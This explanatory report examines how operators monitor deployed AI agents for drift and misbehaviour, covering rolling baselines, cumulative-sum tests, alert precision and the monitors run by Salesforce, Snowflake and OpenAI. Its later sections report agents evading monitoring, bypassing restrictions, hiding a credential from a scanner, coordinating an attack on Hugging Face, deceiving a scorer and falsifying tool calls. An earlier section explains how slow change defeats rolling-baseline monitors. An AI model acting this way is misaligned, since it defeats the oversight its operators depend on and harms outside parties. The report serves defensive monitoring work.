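The main argument for automatic updating is that normal behaviour changes faster than people can review it. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. Reviewing 50 runs for each weekly update, at five minutes per run, would take about four hours a week for one agent. Twenty agents would require more than 80 hours a week, the work of two full-time employees.

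Automatic recalibration does not distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. Suppose a faulty edit to the refund agent's instructions cuts escalations from 100 a day to 40. After a week, a 7-day window contains only data from after the edit, so the alerts stop even if nobody has looked at them. A fault that reduced escalations gradually could pass without any alert. CloudWatch offers fast, normal and slow adaptation, and AWS states that faster adaptation makes the software more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. Slower adaptation reduces this risk but prolongs the false alarms after a legitimate change.

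Review can also catch errors that were in the baseline from the start, such as the wrongful gift-card refusals, but only if reviewers have time to check each decision against the policy. If a manager approves every update without reading it, the review delays updates without catching any errors.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) combines the two approaches. Users mark alerts as correct or false, the software proposes a new set of reference examples, and a test compares the old set with the new one. The software presents borderline alerts first. Its developers estimate that this would cut the labelling work by a factor of ten, but they have not tested it with users. The labels cover only behaviour that raised an alert, so the refund shop would still need to review a random sample of other decisions.

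The refund shop could also let software update the expected number of requests, the weekday pattern and the mix of products. This is safe because these measures depend on customers and are recorded by systems other than the agent. A person should approve changes to the output bounds and to the decision shares within each type of request, because a fault in the agent can move both. An unexplained fall in escalations would then keep raising alerts until somebody found the cause.

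## How to tell legitimate change from gradual deterioration

A rolling baseline adjusts to a fault in the same way as it adjusts to a legitimate change, such as a new returns policy, because the daily figures don't show why the agent's behaviour changed. Whether the monitor raises an alarm before the baseline adjusts depends mainly on how quickly the behaviour changes and how quickly the baseline follows.

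### How far a rolling baseline trails behind

Suppose a measure changes by *s* a day, and the monitor compares each day's value with the weighted average up to the day before. Call the gap between them *g*(*t*). Overnight, the baseline moves towards the latest value by *αg*(*t*), while the measure moves away by another *s*:

*g*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *α*)*g*(*t*) + *s*

The gap grows until the two movements cancel, when *αg* = *s*, so it settles at *s*/*α*. If it starts at zero, it reaches (*s*/*α*)[1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ] after *n* days.

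Suppose the refund agent's escalations fall by 0.1 percentage points a day from 10%, and *α* is 0.1. The gap settles at 0.1/0.1 = 1 point. The daily share has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, so an alarm at three standard deviations requires a gap of 2.85 points. Chance would push a day over that line perhaps once every month or two, but the days around it would look normal. After 100 days, the agent would have stopped escalating. With a fixed reference of 10%, the gap would pass the alarm threshold on day 29, at 2.9 points, when the agent still escalates 71 requests a day.

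The shorter the baseline's memory, the faster a fault can grow without a sustained alarm. The limit is 2.85*α* points a day. With *α* = 0.25, roughly equivalent to a 7-day window, the limit is 0.71 points a day, enough to eliminate escalations in about two weeks. With *α* = 0.069, roughly equivalent to a 28-day window, it is 0.20 points a day.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove that if a measure tracked with a rolling window jumps to a new level and stays there, the alarm rate returns to normal once the window contains only data from after the jump. In their simulation, five agents based on GPT-4o-mini exchanged answers to 50 questions. The right answers to ten questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A chart with fixed limits raised repeated alarms over this legitimate learning.

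A chart that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 rounds avoided most of those alarms. It also raised few alarms when one agent gradually began replacing its answers with a set phrase over 800 rounds, although the other agents became less accurate. When the same change took ten rounds, the chart clearly detected it. Anyone who can influence the data a detector learns from can deliberately exploit this weakness by making a change slowly.

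Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can accept all genuine learning and detect every slow attack. Their theorem about rolling limits assumes independent readings from a stable distribution. They acknowledge that their own simulation does not produce such readings.

### Adding up small departures

A three-standard-deviation alarm treats each day separately, so ten slightly low days in a row count for no more than one. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. Let *z*(*t*) be the number of standard deviations by which the day's escalations fall below the reference. The running total starts at zero and follows this rule:

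*S*(*t*) = max{0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*}

The test raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* each day stops ordinary variation from building up. Because *S* cannot go below zero, a long run of good days cannot offset a later fault.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift that the operator wants to detect. This follows from the general form of the test, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets out. Each observation adds log(*p*₁/*p*₀) to the total, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are its probability densities before and after the shift. For normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that shifts from 0 to *δ*, that logarithm is *δz* − *δ*²/2. Dividing by the constant *δ* leaves *z* − *δ*/2, so *k* = *δ*/2. An observation therefore raises the total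 only if it is closer to the shifted mean than to the original one.

A common choice is *k* = 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a manual page for statistical software, lists *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 as defaults. The table applies these values to the refund agent, leaving out random variation.

| Day | Share escalated | Gap below rolling baseline | Gap below fixed reference | Cumulative sum, fixed reference |
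|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 0.41 points | 0.5 points | 0.03 |
| 10 | 9.0% | 0.65 points | 1.0 points | 1.74 |
| 14 | 8.6% | 0.77 points | 1.4 points | 5.01 |
| 20 | 8.0% | 0.88 points | 2.0 points | 13.1 |
| 29 | 7.1% | 0.95 points | 2.9 points | 32.3 |
| Alarm level | | 2.85 points | 2.85 points | 5 |

The cumulative sum raises the alarm on day 14, when the day's share is only about 1.5 standard deviations below the reference. It should also give fewer false alarms. By a standard approximation, an unchanged agent would set it off about once in 940 days, compared with once in 740 days for an alarm triggered whenever a day's share is at least three standard deviations below the reference.

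Both figures assume independent daily counts and an exactly known reference. If the shop estimated the reference from 28 days and set it one standard error too high, false alarms would come about every 210 days instead of every 940, because a cumulative test also adds up the error in its reference. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic versions of the test often require a known or simple distribution before the change, which is impractical for free text. That requirement is easier to meet for the number of escalations.

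The test loses much of its advantage when the reference is a rolling baseline. With the rolling baseline above, it would raise the alarm on day 23. If escalations fell by 0.04 percentage points a day, however, the gap would settle at 0.42 standard deviations, below the allowance of 0.5, so the total would stay at zero while the share fell from 10% to 6% over 100 days. With a fixed reference, the test would detect this slower fall on day 27.

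A fixed reference has the opposite fault. If a new policy cut escalations from 10% to 6% overnight, the cumulative sum would pass 5 on the second day and keep growing until someone approved a new reference. The shop would then also have to check its other monitors, because, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the guarantees of earlier calibrations, such as conformal ranges, may need rebuilding after such a break.

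### Safeguards and their costs

The shop can keep a fixed reference beside the rolling baseline, using the rolling baseline to detect sudden faults and the fixed reference to detect slow change. If only the fixed reference triggers an alarm, the shop should look for a slow change or an earlier jump that the rolling baseline has already absorbed. Somebody has to investigate each alarm and approve a new reference after each legitimate change. Small approved changes can add up to a large one. Five approved reductions of one point each would halve the agent's escalations, so the shop should also compare each new reference with the original.

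Another safeguard is to limit how far one update may move the baseline. Suppose software updates the baseline every week by at most 0.25 percentage points. If the escalation rate fell by 0.7 points a week, the gap between it and the baseline would grow until it triggered the alarm on day 41. A fall of less than 0.25 points a week could still go undetected, so the shop also needs to limit how far the baseline may move in total from the approved reference. The weekly limit also slows adaptation to legitimate change. After a legitimate fall from 10% to 6%, the baseline would take 16 weeks to catch up unless a person intervened.

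Repeating a standard set of requests on a schedule avoids the effect of case mix, but the choice of requests matters. An agent may still escalate every plainly suspicious request long after it has become less reliable on doubtful ones. The shop could therefore choose 50 requests that the agent escalates about half the time and run each one 20 times. A fall from 50% to 40% would then be about 4.5 times its standard error. These 1,000 runs equal a day's ordinary work, so the shop might do this monthly. As when it compares two versions of the agent, it has to allow for normal variation between runs and add new requests over time.

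None of these methods shows whether the new decisions are right, so staff at the shop still need to review a random sample. At five minutes each, 20 reviews a day take 100 minutes and add up to 600 in 30 days. A rise in wrong decisions from 3% to 5% would then be about 2.9 times the standard error. Random reviews are therefore slow to detect a small decline, but they can show that a large change in behaviour has done no harm.

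### Evidence that agents deteriorate

An agent that stores nothing between requests starts each one from the same state. If its model, instructions and tools also stay the same, it has no obvious way to get gradually worse. Gradual deterioration needs something that accumulates or changes, such as a long conversation, stored notes, retrieved documents or a series of product updates.

#### A simulated decline

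*Agent Drift* projects that task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, a relative fall of 42%, and that people have to intervene about three times as often. Detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions.

These numbers come from 847 simulated workflows, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions about agent behaviour, not how often or how quickly real agents drift. The reported significance levels don't change this, because a simulation can produce very small *p*-values just by running many cases. The paper's limitations section makes the source of the data unclear by referring to 18-month observation windows and financial services data, although the methods section describes simulated histories.

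The comparison is also partly circular. *Agent Drift* classifies a system as drifting by its stability index, and one of the index's 12 components is the rate of human intervention, so systems with low scores will tend to need more intervention by definition. The baseline for each workflow is only its first 20 interactions. For a refund agent that escalates 10% of requests, an escalation rate estimated from 20 decisions would have a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

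#### Long conversations

Language models can deteriorate quickly within a single conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn tasks, such as tracking a budget or a warehouse's stock. Software calculated the correct answer at every turn. When the models worked from the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even where the questions did not get harder. When they received a correct summary of the current state instead, accuracy after turn 20 was between 65% and 71%.

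Consistency measures gave little warning. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement between repeated answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, and the similarity of the reasoning texts rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has adopted a wrong stock figure can keep reasoning from it in much the same words. Monitoring the refund agent only for erratic behaviour would miss this kind of error.

The decline also began at the first turn, so there was no sound period to use as a reference. Şenol then removed the decline by giving the models the correct summaries, and tested whether detectors flagged planned increases in difficulty. CUSUM tests on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes in one model and 1 of 18 in another. The tests could not raise an alarm before turn 40, after some of the changes had already happened, and the short record also limited detection. In Şenol's simulations, accuracy had to drop by about 50 points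 to be detected reliably in a single 100-turn conversation. Pooling six conversations lowered this threshold to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10.

The three models were well behind the best available, and the tasks depended heavily on keeping exact totals, so the size of the decline may not carry over to other agents. Şenol also did not separate the effects of a long history, a growing number of updates and earlier mistakes. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models from ten organisations changed their manner of responding over long programming sessions. Its main results come from one session, with two more used as a check. A change of manner also does not necessarily make the work worse.

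#### Information lost between steps

Long-running agents often summarise or pass on earlier material, and important facts can be lost when they do. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes two measures of such losses. One, "closure", compares what one step returns with what the next step receives. Closure fails if, for example, a stock check returns "out of stock" but a summary drops this before the refund agent's next prompt.

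The other measure, "contribution", is the share of the remaining uncertainty about the next message that a message resolves. With *S* for the previous message, *A* for the current one, *S′* for the next and *H* for uncertainty in bits, it is:

*ε* = 1 − *H*(*S′* | *S*, *A*) / *H*(*S′* | *S*)

If the next message has 2 bits of uncertainty given the previous message, and 1.5 bits given both the previous and current messages, the current message's contribution is 25%. Replacing messages with others from the same conversation reduced the median contribution by 87% to 92%, depending on how the researchers chose the replacements. The measure therefore responds to whether messages belong together.

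That does not yet amount to detecting deterioration. The logs recorded each message only once, so what one step sent and what the next received were identical by construction, and closure could not fail. Many conversations were too short or irregular to give a clear reading of contribution. Of 58 conversations between a person and the model, 25 gave a clear reading for the model's messages, and all 58 came from one author. No single level of contribution is healthy in every case, so an operator would still need a baseline for it. Hafez and colleagues state that they have not measured false alarms or delays and do not present the measures as a validated detector.

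#### Stored memories

Notes that an agent saves from earlier work can carry a fault from one request to the next. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify harmful notes by testing their effects. They return an agent to the point just before an action, rewrite one note to remove the suspect instruction, and continue the run with both the original note and the rewritten one. They then check whether the rewrite changes the next action, stops an attack, removes a policy violation or makes a failed task succeed. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.

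Every note requires its own rerun, which is too slow for live use. Pan and colleagues therefore use the results to train a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model that scores notes before the agent acts. On the hardest of three benchmarks, with an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, this model detected 55% of the notes that caused drift while flagging 10% of the others. About 4% of the notes caused drift, so roughly one in five flagged notes would have caused it.

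In live tests, the system rewrote the notes it flagged. Against planted notes that stayed dormant until a trigger appeared, it cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 77.4% to 3.3%. It added an average of 1.52 seconds per task, compared with 6.19 seconds for the fastest alternative.

The "drift" in these results came from harmful notes in attack benchmarks, and one such note can change an agent's behaviour as soon as the agent retrieves it. The tests don't show whether ordinary notes gradually make an agent worse. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that testing one note at a time misses interactions between notes. If two notes each tell the refund agent to settle doubtful cases itself, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both would appear harmless.

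The slower, offline procedure could still help the refund shop after an alarm. The shop could rerun recent requests without any stored notes, then with only some groups of notes removed. If escalations returned to 10%, the notes would be the likely cause. The shop would still have to decide whether the advice in the notes was bad.

#### Deployed products

One of the clearest records from a deployed agent concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users began to report worse results in early March 2026. The company eventually traced the reports to three changes:

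| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says the reports were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its tests nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

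Anthropic also made the first change deliberately, after its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter delays. The company reversed the change because users preferred the better results. Correctly detecting the drop with a monitor would not have settled whether the shorter delays justified it.

Users also examined their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and reported a shift in Claude's behaviour. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the agent's instructions more broadly and to make releases more gradual. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers.

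In an earlier case, an update to the software running Claude Opus 4.1 reduced quality for some requests for 56.5 hours in August 2025, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Both cases involved distinct changes, although the later one looked gradual overall. If the refund shop released three faulty updates to different groups of customers, its daily average might also decline gradually. Separate charts for each version and customer group would be more likely to show the individual drops.

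These cases show that deployed agents can get worse and that the cause may take weeks to find, but not that an agent can deteriorate slowly when nobody has changed it. To show that, an operator would have to keep the model, instructions and tools fixed for months, repeat the same requests and record what the agent stored. *Nautilus Compass*, for example, tests its drift detector on synthetic data and has not yet followed real users over time.

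### Fewer escalations from a better agent

Suppose the refund agent's escalations fall from 100 to 60 a day over two months. The mix of requests has not changed, and repeated test cases confirm that the agent now settles doubtful requests it used to pass to staff. The agent may have become overconfident, or it may have learned from stored notes of how staff resolved similar requests and now need their help less often. Either change can produce the same daily counts, cumulative sum and test results.

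The shop could collect 200 requests that the old version would have escalated and the current version settled, and ask staff to judge the decisions without knowing who made them. If staff approve 188, the agent is right about 94% of the time on such requests, with a 95% interval from roughly 91% to 97%. The shop would also need to know how often staff make mistakes on the same kind of request. If staff are right 95% of the time, 200 reviews are too few to show whether they or the agent decide better.

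Even if management knew the exact error rate, it would still have to decide whether the change is acceptable. At 6%, the agent would make about 2.4 wrong decisions a day on the 40 requests that no longer reach staff. That may be a reasonable trade-off if most of the errors are underpayments of a few dollars, and a poor one if they include refusals to refund a dangerous heater. Some escalations also have a purpose other than accuracy. If the shop has promised that a person will read every request that mentions a bereavement, it breaks that promise when the agent settles one alone, even if the decision is correct.

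## What monitors have found in use and what their alerts cost

Someone has to investigate each alert before the operator knows whether the agent has got worse, improved or merely met an unusual case. When real faults are rare, investigators spend most of their time on runs where nothing went wrong.

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs, of which 10 are bad. It catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Its precision is 9/109, or about 8%. With *π* for the share of runs that are bad, *s* for the share of bad runs the monitor catches and *f* for the share of good runs it flags:

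precision = *πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

Catching the tenth bad run would raise precision only to 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one good run in 11,000. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of runs correctly.

The burden also depends on the number of runs. The refund agent completes 1,000 runs a day, so the shop would receive about one false alert a day. With the same monitor, a company with 1.8 million runs a day would receive about 1,800.

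A second check can remove many of the false alerts. If it passes on 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones, staff receive about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones. Precision rises to 45%, but one more bad run goes undetected. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. A second model that rereads the same trace will probably repeat some of the first check's errors unless it also has new information, such as what the user had permission to do.

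### Salesforce's baselines for users, agents and organisations

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relations, and its customers build their own agents on its Agentforce platform. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a conference talk by Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), describes how Salesforce's security team monitors these agents. The platform receives about 1.8 million prompts a day, and the monitor produces fewer than 30 alerts. The monitor does not read the customers' prompts, which Rittinghouse and Huang treat as private data.

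According to a summary of the transcript of *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the software measures how often the agent called a database in each session, what proportion of the data it read, how rarely agents use the fields it read and whether those fields contain personal information. It compares these measures with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. It scores each departure in standard deviations and combines the scores to identify sessions that deserve attention.

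If each of the three baselines wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions and their errors were independent, all three would flag only one innocent session in a million. In practice, a rare but legitimate task, such as an annual audit, may be unusual by all three baselines. Combining the scores can also hide abuse that is unusual for the user but normal for the agent. Still, the speakers found that baselines for agents within an organisation produced substantially fewer false alarms than baselines for users alone, because an agent's design restricts what it does.

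The team abandoned a score for the complexity of each database query, which had seemed promising because they expected data thieves to write complicated queries. On Agentforce the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected each agent's design. Simple counts of calls and of sensitive fields gave better results. The team also stopped combining several tables of metadata, which cut the model's retraining time to a third. Before any of this could work, engineers had to change the logs, which recorded what had happened but not which user or agent was responsible.

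The software raises extra false alarms about a new agent for about 14 days while it builds a baseline. An operator who released a new version every two weeks and started a new baseline each time would never get past this stage. Alerts also arrive 12 to 24 hours late because the software scores sessions in batches. That is soon enough to catch someone who copies a few records every day, but too late to stop a refund agent that pays the same customer 50 times in a minute. Salesforce similarly warns that some of its baseline alerts for ordinary user accounts take hours, and it recommends fixed rules when customers need immediate blocking.

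The security team plans to score sessions as they run and stop any that pass a "statistically impossible" threshold, but it first wants to test this against attacks by an internal team. Even then, automatic stopping would need exceptions for events that are not in the baseline, such as the first refund for a recalled heater.

#### Why 60,000 to 1 is not a detection rate

The ratio of prompts to alerts, about 60,000 to 1, does not measure how accurate the alerts are, although the summary calls it a signal-to-noise ratio. A monitor that picked 30 sessions at random would have the same ratio. The speakers also recommend tuning the detector to produce a desired number of alerts, so the ratio partly reflects how many alerts the staff want.

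Suppose 200 of the day's sessions involve abuse. Even if all 30 alerts are correct, the monitor misses at least 170 of them. If only 20 sessions involve abuse, it might catch them all, with 10 false alerts. The ratio is the same in both cases, so to distinguish them Salesforce would need to know how many alerts were correct and how much abuse the monitor missed. At the time of the talk, the team was still scoring past alerts.

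The measures also mostly track access, so they would miss an agent swapping full and partial refunds. The low number of alerts is therefore not evidence that Agentforce's agents make good decisions.

### Snowflake's reviews of flagged sessions

Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, published what happened when people reviewed its alerts. Its detector reconstructs the sequence of requests, actions and results in a session and looks mainly for users who direct agents towards cyber misuse. It compares the sequence with a written policy and with what the user was allowed to do, rather than with a statistical baseline learned for each agent.

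Staff reviewed 610 flagged sessions from a fixed set of internal data. They confirmed 21 detections, classed 2 as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering or security work. This gives a precision of 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 unresolved cases were real. Snowflake warns that these figures do not measure accuracy in production, partly because the detector itself selected the sessions. For the same reason, they do not show how many real cases the detector missed.

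Most false alerts came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting or reviewing security. Neither the technique nor the model's confidence reliably distinguished this work from misuse. Reviewers needed to know who had set the objective, whether that person had permission and whether the action had any effect. If an employee of the refund shop sent the agent 200 invented complaints to test it, the session might look like fraud until a reviewer found that the manager had approved the test.

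Another account by Snowflake describes a two-stage version. A small model screens every run, and a stronger one examines the flagged runs using information about roles and permissions. During a three-week trial with staff who test Snowflake's security by attacking it, the first stage flagged suspicious activity by every participant. After the second stage took their permitted scope into account, the system issued no alerts in about 6,000 sessions. The trial is useful evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the system would notice a tester who went slightly beyond that scope.

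Snowflake also checked about 12,000 runs by engineers as a control group and flagged three people. In the one confirmed case, an agent had stopped a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary software development that looked like an attempt to map a network. Three cases are too few to estimate precision, since the 95% interval is about 1% to 91%.

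In production, the system handles about 18,000 runs a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. Snowflake separately cites 98.2% accuracy for fast models that could do this kind of work. If all of such a model's errors were false alerts, it would raise about 324 a day at the same volume.

Snowflake had three reasoning models independently review every trace, including those the system had judged benign, which could reveal missed cases. People then examined the cases on which the models disagreed. Snowflake reports no miss rate from this review, and the review would overlook any fault that none of the three models detected.

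### OpenAI's monitors of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. It covers about 99.9% of this internal traffic, and people review more serious cases within 30 minutes. Among other problems, it found agents disguising commands to avoid monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

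SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system checked tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day and at most one for every 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from internal tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. As with Salesforce, the low rate could result from good behaviour, a high alert threshold or a monitor that misses faults.

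When OpenAI compared its monitor's alerts with employee reports, the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with other incidents. This is better evidence than an alert count, but employees tend to notice conspicuous failures, which are also easier for a monitor to detect. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 incidents and the monitor had caught all 20, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar incidents at the 95% confidence level. The comparison gives no estimate of the miss rate for incidents that employees would not notice.

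#### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for a very long time. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the task's own instructions called for publishing them in a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions, then published the results in the repository. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although no one would have approved the outcome.

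OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user probably knows the purpose of the work, which is context that Snowflake's reviewers often needed. But the user also wants the work finished and may be too ready to approve continuing. For the refund agent, a member of staff would have to decide instead of the customer, who wants the money.

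OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. This action might have received a higher severity rating if the command had worked.

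OpenAI had also drawn on these past failures when designing the safeguards, so the test probably overstates how well they would detect new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI gives no alert count or false-alarm rate, but says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that staff have been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Reasoning records after the Hugging Face attack

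In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

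OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought.

Many agents had received tasks that nobody could solve in the required way, and their reasoning suggests that they downloaded private data mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Access records alone would have shown the downloads and suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The agents' stated reasons may be incomplete, but they point to a problem that OpenAI can fix and would not have found in an access log. Removing impossible tasks would take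 away one reason to cheat, which better protection of the answers would not do.

The agents' reasoning also showed that they thought the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter the record of their tool calls. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique, though they could have missed subtler cases.

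In these transcripts, some of the tool calls were false while the reasoning openly discussed how to falsify them, even though tool calls are usually easier to verify than reasoning. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought. An operator can't rely on the reasoning being this open again, but these cases are a good reason to record both reasoning and tool calls.

#### What a baseline for each agent would miss

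A monitor that examined one agent at a time might have flagged that agent's part in the attack, but it would have had more difficulty showing that hundreds of agents were dividing up the work. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed this coordination by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them. They did not test a behavioural baseline, so what one would have detected is inferred from their account.

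Comparing each agent with its peers could have been misleading. The investigators identified 533 agents that were active during the attack and had used the message board for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Once most had done so, an agent that stayed out would have looked unusual. A rolling baseline pooled across all the agents could also have shifted until the attack counted as normal behaviour.

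Totals can reveal changes that are too small to see in any one agent. Suppose 700 agents each use a shared service half a standard deviation more than usual. None comes close to an alarm set at three standard deviations, but if the agents vary independently, their average is about 13 standard errors above normal (0.5 × √700). Real agents often respond to the same events, such as a software failure, so an operator would need to estimate the normal variation of the total directly.

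For agents that should not communicate, a fixed rule is simpler than a behavioural baseline, because the expected number of messages is zero. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A monitor would still have had to recognise them as messages, because they passed through a service that the agents were allowed to use. Heavy traffic had taken that service down on 4 July, which prompted a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the service's installation and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day.

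### The cost of investigating an alert

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. That is about $300 per transcript, although the total also covers their analysis of the messages. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading.

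The analysis agents made the work possible in the time available, but they were not reliable. They produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a malicious action was deceptive. The investigators found no case of an analysis agent lying, but they were not confident they would have detected one. A full investigation, which would also look for causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to METR's recommendations as reported by The Decoder.

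Ordinary alerts take less work, but there are more of them. If each takes half an hour to check, the 109 alerts in the opening example need about 55 hours, or 6 hours for every real fault found. At the same rate, Snowflake's 610 reviews would take 305 hours, or 14.5 hours for each of the 21 confirmed cases.

An operator can compare this cost with the loss an alert might prevent. Suppose a half-hour review costs the refund shop $15 and 8% of alerts point to real faults. Reviewing alerts then pays for itself only if finding a real fault saves more than about $180 on average. Catching a single $20 underpayment would not justify the expense, but catching an error that affects 30 customers a day would. An alert that arrives the next day saves less, because it can prevent only later losses.

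Abnormal AI surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that just over half said they typically needed at least four hours from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repairs. That figure covers all behavioural anomalies, including those of human users, and measures elapsed time rather than hours of work. Abnormal AI sells behavioural security software, so it has an interest in showing that customers need better monitoring.

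The answers about agents are harder to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents said their use of behavioural baselines was mostly or comprehensively in operation, while 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Only about half had baselines that covered agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Yet about 72% felt better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human accounts than by people. Part of the reason may be that non-human accounts include programs with predictable behaviour, such as those that run the same backup every night. Help Net Security also reports that respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use. These are all self-assessments, and none measures how many faults a baseline detected.

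### The comparison that is missing

| Monitor | What it examines | Alerts | What reviews found | Evidence about missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Data access, compared with three baselines | Fewer than 30 a day from 1.8 million prompts | Scoring of past alerts still in progress | None reported |
| Snowflake, flagged sessions | Requests, actions and results | 610 reviewed | 21 confirmed, 561 authorised | None, because the detector chose the sample |
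| Snowflake, control group | The sequence of actions, with roles and permissions | 3 people flagged in about 12,000 runs | 1 confirmed | Three models reread every trace, but no miss rate reported |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Actions and chain of thought | About 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs | Many came from internal tests | Caught everything that employees had reported |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | The whole sequence of actions | Not reported | Not reported | Missed only actions judged to be of low severity in a small replay |

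These figures can't be used to rank the monitors, because Salesforce counts prompts, Snowflake counts sessions or people, and OpenAI counts conversations. The monitors also look for different faults and use different thresholds. Only Snowflake has published how many of its alerts were real, so its 3.4% precision can't be compared with Salesforce's 30 daily alerts.

None of these deployments compares access-only, decision-level and reasoning-level monitoring on the same runs. A fair test would give one monitor the access records, another the access records and decisions, and a third both of these plus the chain of thought. All three could be set to raise the same number of alerts, so that none gained an advantage by flagging more runs. Reviewers would judge the alerts without knowing which monitor had raised them, and record how long each alert took to review.

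The test would also need known faults, because a random sample of ordinary runs would contain too few. In the example with 10 bad runs in 100,000, the monitor misses one, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would have only a 1% chance of including it. The refund shop could plant 100 faults of each kind, including strangers' records opened without cause, swapped refunds and checks skipped before payment, among 100,000 stored requests. If one monitor caught 70 of the 100 swapped refunds and another caught 50, the difference would be about three times its standard error.

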